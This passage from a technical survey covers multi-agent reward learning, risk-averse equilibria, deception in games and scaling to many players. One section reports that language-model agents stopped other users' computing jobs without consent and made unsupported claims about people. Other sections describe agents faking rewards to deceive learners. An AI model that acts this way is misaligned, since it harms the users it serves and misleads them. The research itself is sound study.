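The requirement that no $c_i$ be negative limits how precise the players can be. Let $\xi_{i,j}$ be the smallest multiple of $\nu_j$ that we have to subtract from $D_i$ to make it concave in $\pi_j$. It gets smaller as player $i$ becomes more risk-averse. For two players, the condition is

$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \geq \xi_{1,2}\, \xi_{2,1}.$$

With entropic risk and $\nu_i(\pi_i) = -\sum_a \log \pi_i(a)$, each $\xi$ is $1/\tau$, so the condition becomes $\lambda_1 \tau_1 \lambda_2 \tau_2 \geq 1$. More risk-averse players can therefore be less noisy, and a larger $\lambda_i \tau_i$ for one player can offset a smaller one for the other. Players who are nearly risk-neutral would need a lot of noise.

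For $n$ players, each must satisfy

$$\lambda_i \geq \sum_{j \neq i} \xi_{j,i}.$$

If all players are alike and each $\xi$ is $1/\tau$, they need $\lambda \tau \geq n - 1$. At $\tau = 10$, the noise $\lambda$ must be at least 0.1 with two players and 0.9 with ten.

The $n$-player theorem also assumes that $D_i$ is jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the other players' strategies. The entropic penalty meets this condition with two players but not with three. Suppose Ann faces Bob and Cara. If both are certain to help and the adversary's distribution matches their strategies, the penalty is zero. The same holds if both are certain to search. At the midpoint of these two cases, Bob and Cara each choose independently between helping and searching with equal probability, while the adversary has them both help or both search with equal probability. The penalty is then $\log 2 / \tau$,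 but joint convexity would require it to be zero. A penalty that adds up a separate divergence for each opponent satisfies the assumption, but it lets the adversary correlate the opponents' actions without penalty. The $n$-player result therefore holds with this penalty, but its players are more pessimistic than those in the two-player result.

#### The fit to laboratory games

Mazumdar and colleagues compared their conditions with data from economists' experiments in which people played 13 two-player games, all variants of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. In one game, the first player has a safe action that pays 200 or 160 and a risky one that pays 370 or 10. For each game, they found values of $\tau$ and $\lambda$ within the tractable region that reproduced people's average strategies to within 1%.

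The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each game provides two numbers to match, one frequency per player, and the model has four parameters. It shows that the tractable region includes human-like behaviour, but not that the model can predict how people will play a new game. Also, none of the 13 games rewards coordination.

#### Longer games and imperfect models

In Markov games with a fixed number of steps, the players can work backwards from the last step. They compute an RQE for every state, use its value to fill in the payoff tables one step earlier, and repeat. Mazumdar and colleagues tried this with two agents on a six-by-six grid with a cliff. With one choice of parameters, the agents avoided both the cliff and each other, and one never reached its goal. When the agents were less cautious, both reached their goals by riskier routes.

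Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, extend the theory to two-player games that never end. They first prove something useful for players with imperfect reward models. Under a somewhat stronger condition on noise and risk aversion, known as strong monotonicity, a matrix game has only one RQE, and the RQE changes gradually with the rewards. If two payoff tables differ by at most $e$ in any entry, then

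$$\lVert \pi - \pi' \rVert \leq \frac{2\left(\sqrt{|A_1|} + \sqrt{|A_2|}\right)}{\alpha}\, e,$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of player $i$'s actions and $\alpha$ measures how strong the monotonicity is.

In the previous section, Ann helped alone because her model and Bob's differed by 0.01 in what a rescue was worth to her. With entropic risk at $\tau = 2$ and the logarithmic noise term at $\lambda = 0.5$, each of them would help about a third of the time, and these probabilities would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two models.

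The Q-learning result itself comes with severe conditions. The algorithm repeatedly replaces the value of each state with the value of its RQE. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that this converges if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\left(\sqrt{|A_1|} + \sqrt{|A_2|}\right)},$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the penalty can change. With two actions each and $\alpha = L = 1$, this is 0.15, so a reward one step away may count for at most 15% of an immediate one.

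The proof also requires the penalty to satisfy the triangle inequality, which the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't. No smooth penalty can satisfy it, because close to $\pi$ a smooth penalty grows with the square of the distance. If we split a move into $N$ equal steps, the penalty for each step is about proportional to $1/N^2$, so the total goes to zero as $N$ grows. The triangle inequality would then force the penalty for the whole move to be zero. But the strong monotonicity condition is stated in terms of the penalty's second derivatives, so it is unclear which penalties, if any, the theorem covers.

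In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) weaken the requirements on the players and prove convergence from a finite number of samples. Their algorithm updates the policies faster than the estimated values, the reverse of the usual practice. They describe it as the first algorithm with a global guarantee of reaching stationary equilibria in discounted general-sum Markov games without extra assumptions about the game. Both papers prove their results for two players. The first paper says that a generalisation to more players "should be straightforward", and the second says that its results extend easily.

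### Risk aversion in collaborative games

One might expect wary players to collaborate less. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, show that they can collaborate more. They study games in which every player receives a shared reward and pays a private cost for its own effort:

$$r_i(a) = R(a_1, \dots, a_n) - c_i(a_i).$$

Their first theorem covers $n$ players whose efforts add up, with a quadratic shared reward that has diminishing returns. Below a certain cap on $\tau$, the expected shared reward always rises with risk aversion. In their example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. The shared reward is $-\frac{1}{2}(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$ and each robot's cost is $\frac{1}{2}a_i^2$. At equilibrium, each pushes on average by

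$$\frac{1}{3 - \tau\lambda/2}.$$

Risk-neutral robots each push by a third and fall short of the target. A risk-averse robot pushes harder in case its partner pushes too little. Both robots do best at $\tau\lambda = 1$, where each pushes by 0.4.

Qu and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but the noise lowers each robot's payoff by $0.75\lambda$, while risk aversion raises it by at most 0.011. The robots therefore do better than in the noise-free Nash equilibrium only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.015.

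The second theorem limits free-riding in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. For any $\delta > 0$, the players' expected costs differ by at most $\delta$ in every RQE once $\tau > C/\delta^2$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game and the noise. Suppose a task succeeds if at least one player works, and working costs 0.4. One player can do all the work while the other does nothing. A risk-averse free-rider gives extra weight to the chance that its partner stops, which would leave it with nothing, so it starts to contribute.

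#### Experiments with unfamiliar partners

Qu and colleagues turned the idea into a training algorithm, SRPO. Each player trains with an adversary that replaces the partner and tries to lower the player's reward, but is penalised for departing from what the partner currently does. Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, a standard method in which each player trains independently and without risk aversion. The main test paired players with partners from separate training runs.

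In a simplified version of Overcooked, moving carries a penalty of 0.2 and putting an onion in the pot gives the team a reward of 10. IPPO produced a free-rider in all 30 training runs. Two free-riders from different runs achieved little when paired. With SRPO, both players worked, and they did about as well with new partners as with familiar ones. In a game of tag with two chasers, SRPO players did slightly worse than IPPO players in training but much better with a new partner or against a new runner.

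In a simulated warehouse, robots trained in groups of four and then worked in groups of up to ten. IPPO's delivery rate fell quickly as collisions increased, while SRPO's fell less. All the robots in a group shared one policy during training, so the test shows that the policy can work in larger groups but doesn't show that ten separate learners would find it.

The last test used pairs of language models that debate mathematics problems. Qu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models got it right:

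| Pair of Qwen models, by number of parameters | IPPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion and 0.6 billion | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 billion and 3 billion | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 billion and 4 billion | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 billion and 3 billion | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 billion and 4 billion | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 billion and 4 billion | 70.6% | 73.2% |

SRPO was better for every pair. It also helped when the partner was a Llama model without debate training, raising the Qwen models' own accuracy by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. The debate experiments don't test the tractability theory, because they set the noise to zero, which violates the theory's conditions.

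The experiments support using risk aversion to prepare for unfamiliar players. The players trained in simulators that supplied the rewards, so the experiments don't involve learned reward models.

### What players give up relative to Nash

Whether risk aversion helps depends on how the players' efforts combine. In the robot example, one player's effort can replace the other's, so a player who expects less from its partner does more. In the rescue game, help is useless unless everyone helps, so expecting less from the others reduces a player's own effort.

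The two-player rescue game also fits Qu and colleagues' second theorem. We can write it as a shared reward of 2.5 if both players help and 1 otherwise, with a private penalty of 1 for helping. But neither all-help nor all-search involves free-riding, so removing free-riding doesn't favour all-help over all-search.

For two identical players with entropic risk and the logarithmic noise term, the tractability condition is $\lambda\tau \geq 1$. At the limit, where $\lambda\tau = 1$, the rescue game has only one RQE:

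| Risk aversion $\tau$ | Noise $\lambda$ | How often each player helps | Average payoff | Gain from always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The players do worse than in either of the game's pure Nash equilibria, which give rewards of 1 and 1.5. Each player could also increase its true reward by deviating alone. All-help has disappeared, and increasing $\tau$ along this limit only brings the players closer to all-search.

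The loss grows with the number of players. With ten players, $\tau = 2$ and the penalty that treats each opponent separately, the condition requires $\lambda \geq 4.5$. Each player then helps 47% of the time, almost always without success, and earns 0.53 on average, when searching would have earned 1.

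## When the players' interests partly conflict

In the joint-rescue game, everyone has the same favourite outcome, so players who understand one another can all do well. When interests partly conflict, players can know everyone's rewards exactly, find the game's only equilibrium and still all do badly. They may also have a reason to hide what they want.

### A public-goods game

Suppose each of $n$ players can contribute 1 to a common pot or keep it. The pot is multiplied by 1.8 and split equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. If everyone contributes, each gains 0.8. But a player gets back only $1.8/n$ of its own contribution, so it loses $1 - 1.8/n$ by contributing, whatever the others do. This loss is 0.1 with two players and 0.82 with ten.

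In the only Nash equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. A shared signal can't improve on this, because a player who was sometimes supposed to contribute would gain by never contributing. The game also has a potential, so players who take turns improving their own payoffs will reach this equilibrium, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

Players who care about one another can do better. Let $\omega$ be the weight that a player puts on each other player's payoff. Contributing is worthwhile if

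$$-1 + \frac{1.8}{n} + \omega\,(n-1)\,\frac{1.8}{n} > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \omega > \frac{n - 1.8}{1.8\,(n-1)}.$$

The threshold rises with the number of players, from 0.11 for two to 0.33 for three and 0.51 for ten. In a group of ten, each player must care about every other player's payoff more than half as much as its own, compared with about a tenth as much in a pair.

Selfish players can also contribute if they play repeatedly. Suppose they all stop contributing forever once anyone fails to contribute. A player who keeps its 1 gains $(n-1.8)/n$ in that round and loses 0.8 in every later one. Contributing is then an equilibrium if the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least $(n-1.8)/(1.8(n-1))$, the same threshold as before. Never contributing is still an equilibrium, so the players have to settle on one of them.

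### Acting out a false reward

Players can signal their intent through their actions, as the cars at the intersection did, but they can also mislead each other. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) point out in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that players with a shared goal have no incentive to hide or falsify information. The joint-rescue game doesn't reward deception either, even though the players' rewards aren't identical. If Bob expects Ann to help, she can get 1.5 by helping, and she couldn't get more by deceiving him.

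*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Its example has the same payoffs as the following negotiation over a fixed amount. Ann proposes to keep a share $x$ of 1 unit. If Bob accepts, he gets $1-x$. If he declines, she gets nothing and he gets $v$ from somewhere else. Ann doesn't know $v$, but she can learn it by watching which proposals he accepts.

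If $v = 0.2$ and Bob responds honestly, Ann will learn to keep 0.8 and leave him 0.2. If he acts as though $v$ were 0.9, she will learn to keep 0.1 and leave him 0.9. More data won't help her, because Bob is behaving exactly like someone who has the better alternative. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes such imitation as probably the most common form of follower deception in practice.

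Birmpas and colleagues prove that in any finite game of this type, the follower can compute fake payoffs that are optimal for him, or arbitrarily close to optimal, in polynomial time. He can't push the leader below the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever he does, but in the example that payoff is zero.

A player can benefit from sending false signals even when doing so requires a sacrifice. In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulate a buyer who walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller watches, uses Bayesian IRL to infer how much the buyer likes each fruit, and then sets prices for a later purchase.

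Suppose the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, while the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5. Each step reduces the buyer's reward by 1. An honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. A buyer who anticipates the seller's inference takes the apple and loses 0.5, so that the orange will be cheaper later. In the simulation, such buyers chose a very close apple whatever their preferences.

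A player can also hide its reward without acting as if it had a different one. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) studies how to do this over a single trajectory, and notes that the aim could be described as making IRL difficult. Asking players about their preferences doesn't solve the problem, because they can lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when existing methods train a policy on several people's comparisons, one strategic person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

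### Deceiving players who don't model rewards

A player who doesn't use a reward model can still be deceived. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games against an opponent who responds only to how often each action has occurred. It defines the deception bonus as how much more payoff a player can get from the best sequence of actions than from the best fixed strategy they could announce in advance.

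In one game, Ann and Bob play matching pennies, but Bob also has a third action that always gives him slightly more than zero. Each round, he chooses the action that would have earned him the most against Ann's past actions. Ann alternates between heads and tails. When she has shown one side more often, Bob bets on it and she shows the other, winning 1. When the counts are equal, he takes his third action and she gets 0. She therefore earns about 1/2 per round, while the best strategy she could announce in advance would earn her 0.

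Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others, such as those where the opponent has an action that is always best. For example, nobody can trick a selfish player into contributing in a single round of the public-goods game, because no belief about the others would make contributing worthwhile. Finding even an approximately optimal deception can be NP-hard, though it is feasible against opponents with short memories or when the deceiver has few actions.

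Even players who see only their own payoffs can be deceived. They typically make small random changes to their actions to learn which changes raise their payoffs. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2024) shows that a player who knows how others explore can distort what they learn about their own best responses. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026), the deceiver coordinates its exploration with the victim's, so the victim misjudges the effects of its own actions, which can move the game to a different steady state. The victim could defend itself by adding randomness that the deceiver can't observe.

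### The cost of suspicion

A player can defend against false signals by modelling the deceiver. When the seller in the fruit game expects the buyer to cheat, it ignores purchases of a nearby apple, which leaves a more sophisticated buyer little room to deceive it further. But the seller also learns nothing from an honest buyer who takes that apple. Alon and colleagues emphasise that theory of mind alone doesn't cause the deception, which arises only when the players' interests differ.

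In their later work on the ultimatum game, a sender deceives a receiver that can't model it. In each of 12 rounds, the sender offers a split of 1 unit of money, and neither player gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver's list of reward profiles covers two self-interested senders, who start low and raise their offers after refusals, and one who makes random offers. Refusing a random sender is pointless because it won't change later offers.

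A sender who knows this begins with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random. The sender then offers much less. Under the random profile, every offer is equally likely, so low offers aren't evidence against it. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

Alon and colleagues have the receiver also check whether the offers look typical of any profile on its list and whether its total reward is within the range it expected. If no profile passes both checks, the receiver takes this as evidence that its model has failed and refuses all further offers, even if it can't explain the trick. A sender who knows about this threat makes more varied and generous offers, which narrows the gap in earnings.

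A receiver that applies strict checks can mistake a genuinely random sender for a deceiver and turn down money as a result. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports similar losses in simulations where overly cautious players suspect honest partners of deception.

### Separating altruism from a player's own reward

Honest behaviour can mislead an observer too, because a player may contribute out of concern for others or because it enjoys contributing. Suppose Bob follows the logit rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ and contributes to a two-player pot 54% of the time. He could be altruistic, with $\omega = 0.2$, or he could be selfish but get pleasure worth 0.18 from contributing. In a group of ten, the altruistic Bob would contribute 27% of the time and the selfish one 22%, so observing him in both groups can distinguish the two explanations.

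Villin and Dimitrakakis use changes in a group's members instead of its size. They write player $i$'s total reward as

$$R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + \frac{\kappa_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq i} r_k(s, a_k),$$

where $r_i$ is its own, intrinsic reward and $\kappa_i$ its altruism. At $\kappa_i = 1$, the player values the others' average reward as much as its own, and a negative value means that it wants to harm them. Since intrinsic rewards depend only on the state and a player's own action, players affect one another's rewards by changing the state.

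The earlier condition for identifying intrinsic rewards, that each player appears in two sufficiently different groups, is also enough when altruism is unknown. An observer who knows how noisy the players are can then determine their altruism exactly. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that rewards determine a unique quantal response equilibrium, which isn't true of the two-player rescue game at $\lambda = 0.1$. Their identification argument doesn't need uniqueness, because it uses only the equilibrium conditions on the observed policies.

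Their best method first estimates the policies from the data, then looks for rewards under which each policy is close to a quantal response to the others. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, using four simulated players and 200 trajectories. Its error in estimating altruism, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, was 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Haynam and colleagues' MAMQL, adapted to estimate altruism, had an error of 0.855 with one group.

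In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. All were selfish or slightly hostile to one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the learned intrinsic rewards, and set its altruism to different levels:

| Source of the learned rewards | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
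| Best method, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Best method, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

The last column compares the chef's results with those it would get with an AI partner that knew the true rewards. With MAMQL's rewards, making the AI more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because the AI was trying to give the chef something the chef didn't want.

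### Cooperation without reward models

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, in which the players are sequence models (neural networks that choose each action based on the history so far). They play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-player public-goods game. In both games, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

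During training, each learner spends half its games playing another learner and half playing a randomly drawn fixed strategy that reacts only to the previous round. Nobody tells the learner which kind of opponent it has, so it must work this out during the game. Learners trained this way came to cooperate with one another under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, neither of which estimates the other player's reward.

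Learners that trained only with each other ended up defecting. Learners also defected when they were told at the start whether they faced another learner or a fixed strategy, and which strategy it was, so more information about the opponent led to a worse outcome.

Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, and tested each step separately:

1. Meeting varied opponents teaches a player to adapt within a game. A player trained against the fixed strategies quickly found good responses to them.
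2. An adaptive player is open to extortion, in which its opponent makes cooperation worthwhile for it but keeps the larger share. A new player trained against a frozen adaptive player learned to do this.
3. When two extortionate players meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Training two of them together made both more cooperative.

A player that is told who its opponent is doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the process never starts. This explanation fits the experiments well, but they cover only one game, with two players at a time. The learners also played that game many times during training, and the results don't show whether they would cooperate with a learner trained elsewhere.

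### One agent per user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested language-model agents acting for people who compete for a shared resource. In the team condition, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. In the coordinator condition, one agent served everyone. The study had 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models in each.

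In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers wanted to merge their code before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The results for two of Anthropic's models, averaged over each setting's scenarios, were:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
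|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, successful bookings | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group orders and trips. Coordinators fulfilled one user's special request about twice as often as teams did.

Besides conflict of interest, these gaps could arise because a coordinator has everyone's information in one place. Paliskara and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't test separate agents that shared a single goal. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents with a shared goal also do much worse together than one agent with the same total workload.

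Many of the failures were ordinary. In the computing task, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the personal-assistant task, the agent that placed the order had almost always received the special request but often hadn't read it yet. Blocking orders until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of Opus 5's failed runs into successes, compared with 46% for repeating the runs unchanged. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3%, above the coordinator's.

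GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved a higher total value, so a high group score doesn't rule out harm to individual users. In the personal-assistant task, a Claude judge found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs with the two Claude models. These claims may have been mistakes rather than strategic lies, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check the judge against human ratings.

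### Modelling rewards or learning to adapt

A player that infers rewards can be misled into inferring false ones, but a player that only counts past actions or follows its own payoffs can be manipulated too. This risk therefore doesn't favour either approach. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, vulnerability to extortion even helps produce cooperation.

Reward models have a clearer advantage when a player wants to help someone, as in the kitchen, or when it meets a partner under new conditions. A player that knows Bob's altruism can predict that he will contribute in a pair but not in a group of ten. An adaptive player would have to play with him in both to find this out. Adaptation is more useful when the players meet repeatedly and already know that cooperation would benefit everyone, but have no immediate reason to cooperate. In the public-goods game, knowing everyone's payoffs doesn't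 change the one-round equilibrium, but responding to past behaviour can make contributing worthwhile.

The approaches can be combined. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains players to influence others through an explicit model of their beliefs. This improved behaviour in some simple mixed-interest games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on the quality of the value estimates and the size of the learning signal.

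Players may also need a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In the code-merging task, Opus 5 teams, even without a leader, came close to 97% of the best possible value once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority. That order wasn't any programmer's reward function, so the agents couldn't have learned it just by inferring what each programmer wanted.

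## Going from two players to many

Most of the reward-learning methods described so far were tested with two players. Their equations usually extend to larger groups, as Wu and colleagues say of their own, but some quantities in them grow so fast with the number of players that no player could compute them in a group of ten.

### What grows with the group

Suppose each player has eight actions and considers three reward profiles for every other player. The numbers then grow with the group size $n$ as follows:

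| | Formula | $n=2$ | $n=3$ | $n=5$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in one player's joint belief about the others | $3^{n-1}$ | 3 | 9 | 81 | 19,683 |
| Entries in one player's separate beliefs about each of them | $3(n-1)$ | 3 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| Models of other players in the whole group | $n(n-1)$ | 2 | 6 | 20 | 90 |
| Joint actions | $8^n$ | 64 | 512 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Branches of recursive reasoning to depth 3 | $(n-1)^3$ | 1 | 8 | 64 | 729 |

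A joint belief gives a probability to every combination of profiles, such as "Bob is keen and Cara is reluctant". The last row counts chains of thought like "Ann thinks that Bob thinks that Cara will help", which form a tree because they branch to $n-1$ other players at every step. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) shows the tree for three players and depth 2. Ann responds to Bob and Cara, and each of them responds to simple models of the other two players, so the tree ends in four simple models.

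Some of this growth does no harm, because every new player brings its own computer. A group of ten has 90 models of other players, but each player holds only nine and can update them while the others update theirs. A decentralised method does not divide the rest of the added work among the players. To find a best response, Ann may have to average over all $8^9$, or about 134 million, combinations of the nine others' actions by herself.

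The tree of recursive reasoning shrinks if all players use the same models of one another. Ann and Bob then make the same prediction about Cara, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. Reasoning to depth $d$ takes about $nd$ policies instead of $(n-1)^d$ branches. For ten players and depth 3, that is 30 policies instead of 729 branches. This shortcut fails if Ann thinks Bob is wrong about Cara.

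### Cooperation needs more confidence

More players can also make cooperation harder, even for a player with unlimited computing power. In the joint-rescue game, if each of the other $n-1$ players helps independently with probability $p$, helping is worth $1.5\,p^{\,n-1}$, so helping beats searching only if $p$ is above $(2/3)^{1/(n-1)}$.

| Players | Value of helping if $p = 0.8$ | Confidence needed in each other player | Helpful acts Ann must see from each |
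|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.90 | No number is enough |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.96 | No number is enough |

The last column uses the two profiles from Ann's earlier example, with equal starting beliefs. A keen player helps 90% of the time and a reluctant one 20%. With five players, Ann searches even if she is certain all the others are keen, because $1.5 \times 0.9^4$ is only 0.98. Errors in her forecasts also add up across the other players, as the bounds on wrong models showed.

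This happens because the rescue succeeds only if everyone helps. If two helpers were enough, adding a third player would make helping more attractive, raising its value from 1.20 to 1.44 at $p = 0.8$.

### Separate beliefs about each player

The simplest way to avoid 19,683 entries is to keep a separate belief about each player. This loses no information if Ann's starting beliefs about the others are independent, she sees what each of them does, and each player's profile affects only that player's own actions. Bayes' rule then keeps the beliefs independent.

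If Ann sees only the outcome, keeping a separate belief about each player becomes an approximation. Suppose she helps in a three-player rescue and it fails, but she can't tell who was missing. The probability that Bob and Cara are both keen falls from 25% to 7%. If Ann stores only the probability that each is keen, now 36%, and multiplies the two, she gets 13%.

A player who forms a separate belief about each of the others can also miss that they act together. Suppose Bob and Cara are old teammates who always make the same choice, helping 80% of the time and searching otherwise. Helping is then worth 1.20 to Ann. If she knows only that each of them helps 80% of the time and treats their choices as independent, she values helping at 0.96 and searches.

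For some rewards, the joint belief is unnecessary even when profiles are correlated. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, study vehicles whose costs consist of a private part and one collision term for each other vehicle. Let $x_i$ be vehicle $i$'s trajectory, $x_j^m$ the trajectory that vehicle $j$ follows if it has profile $m$, and $b_j(m)$ the probability of that profile. Vehicle $i$'s expected cost is

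$$c_i(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{m} b_j(m)\, c_{ij}(x_i, x_j^m).$$

Each term involves only one other vehicle, so with ten players and three profiles, vehicle $i$ needs only the 27 separate probabilities. The joint-rescue reward doesn't split up like this, because success depends on all the players at once.

Huang and colleagues treat each profile of each vehicle as a separate player. If two vehicles assign the same penalty to being close to each other, the game is a potential game, and parallel processes, one per profile, can search for the minimum of its potential function. For three vehicles with 25 profiles in total, this took 0.18 seconds. A centralised potential-game solver took 40 seconds, and a general game solver hadn't finished after ten minutes.

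They also ran 500 simulated crossings in which one vehicle didn't know how fast the others wanted to go. Its closest distance to them averaged 2.83 metres when it planned for all profiles and 2.39 metres when it planned only for the most likely one. Updating its beliefs during the crossing raised these averages to 2.95 and 2.87 metres, so learning helped much more when the vehicle planned for only one profile.

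These tests had many profiles but at most three vehicles. The method also assumes that all players start from the same beliefs and know that they do. In the crossings, the other vehicles already knew everyone's intentions, so the expert-peer assumption was true by design.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to keep the number of models small. A player first learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its past actions, where it can check the answer. It then applies the same network to every other player's actions and merges the results into one summary that doesn't depend on the order of the players. This works only if other players' actions reflect their goals in roughly the same way as the first player's do.

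In simulated StarCraft battles, MetaMind's win rate after limited training was 54% higher than that of earlier decentralised methods of its kind. The units in such battles share a team reward, so the result is weak evidence of how well MetaMind would work for players whose interests differ. The goals it infers are vectors in the network's internal representation. They help with prediction, but Ann can't read directly from them what a rescue is worth to Bob.

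### Counting actions instead of tracking players

In many tasks, the outcome depends on how many players take each action, not on which players take it. If all firefighters of one kind throw the same amount of water, any three of them have the same effect on the fire. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) uses this property, known as action anonymity, in interactive POMDPs. These are planning problems in which a player is uncertain about the state of the world and about the other players, who may have models of their own.

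The planner replaces joint actions with counts, such as "four players spray, three refill and two wait". Nine other players can spread over eight actions in $\binom{16}{7} = 11{,}440$ ways if only the counts matter, compared with 134 million if it also matters who takes which action. If the nine consist of five players of one kind and four of another, the planner counts each kind separately, which gives $792 \times 330 = 261{,}360$ combinations. In the ten-player rescue game, Ann needs to consider ten counts instead of 512 combinations.

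The 2015 paper proves that planning with counts remains optimal if the task has this structure, but planning this way doesn't reduce the number of models. As *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) explains, a player can't see what the others choose, so it estimates how likely each count is from the policies it has computed for its models of them. Two players of the same kind can still have different beliefs and therefore act differently. The method reduces the computation needed to use beliefs about others, but the planner has to get the candidate rewards from another source.

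### Mean-field games

A mean-field game models a very large group by replacing the other players with the distribution of their states and actions. Each player plans against that distribution, and at equilibrium the players' plans together reproduce it. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, write that, under certain conditions on the game, the resulting policy is nearly an equilibrium of the $n$-player game, with an error that vanishes as $n$ grows.

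In the public-goods game, the error comes from treating the average contribution as fixed, which ignores the $1.8/n$ that a player gets back from its own contribution. This return is 0.90 in a pair, 0.18 in a group of ten and 0.018 in a group of a hundred.

A mean-field model doesn't make the joint-rescue game easier, because it works only when rewards change little if one player changes its action. If 99 out of 100 players help, the crowd looks almost the same as when everybody helps, but each helper gets 0 instead of 1.5. The same problem arises in traffic, where a car must avoid the particular car next to it, however many others are on the road.

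Inverse versions learn the reward from a crowd's behaviour. This is difficult because the distribution of behaviour depends on the equilibrium, which depends on the unknown reward. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) describes an earlier solution that estimates the distribution from the demonstrations and keeps it fixed while learning the reward. With enough demonstrations, the learned parameter approaches the best one. This method closely resembles Fu and colleagues' single-agent reduction, with a crowd in place of individual players. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the approach to games where players care about their long-run average reward.

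The usual mean-field game gives every player the same reward function, which removes most of the original problem. If half the crowd wants to go left and half wants to go right, a single function that describes the crowd doesn't describe any one person in it. But players can respond to an average without being identical. In *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking Algorithm in Aggregative Games for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), each robot has its own target position and dynamics, and the other robots affect its cost only through the group's average decision. Under the paper's assumptions, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, so the robots don't have to select one. Each robot knows its own cost and doesn't infer the others'.

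### Modelling only the players who matter

In *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to choose which players a robot should consider, much as a pedestrian in a busy square watches the few people who might bump into her. Computation in common game solvers grows with the cube of the number of players, so a game with three players takes about 1/37 as much computation as a game with ten.

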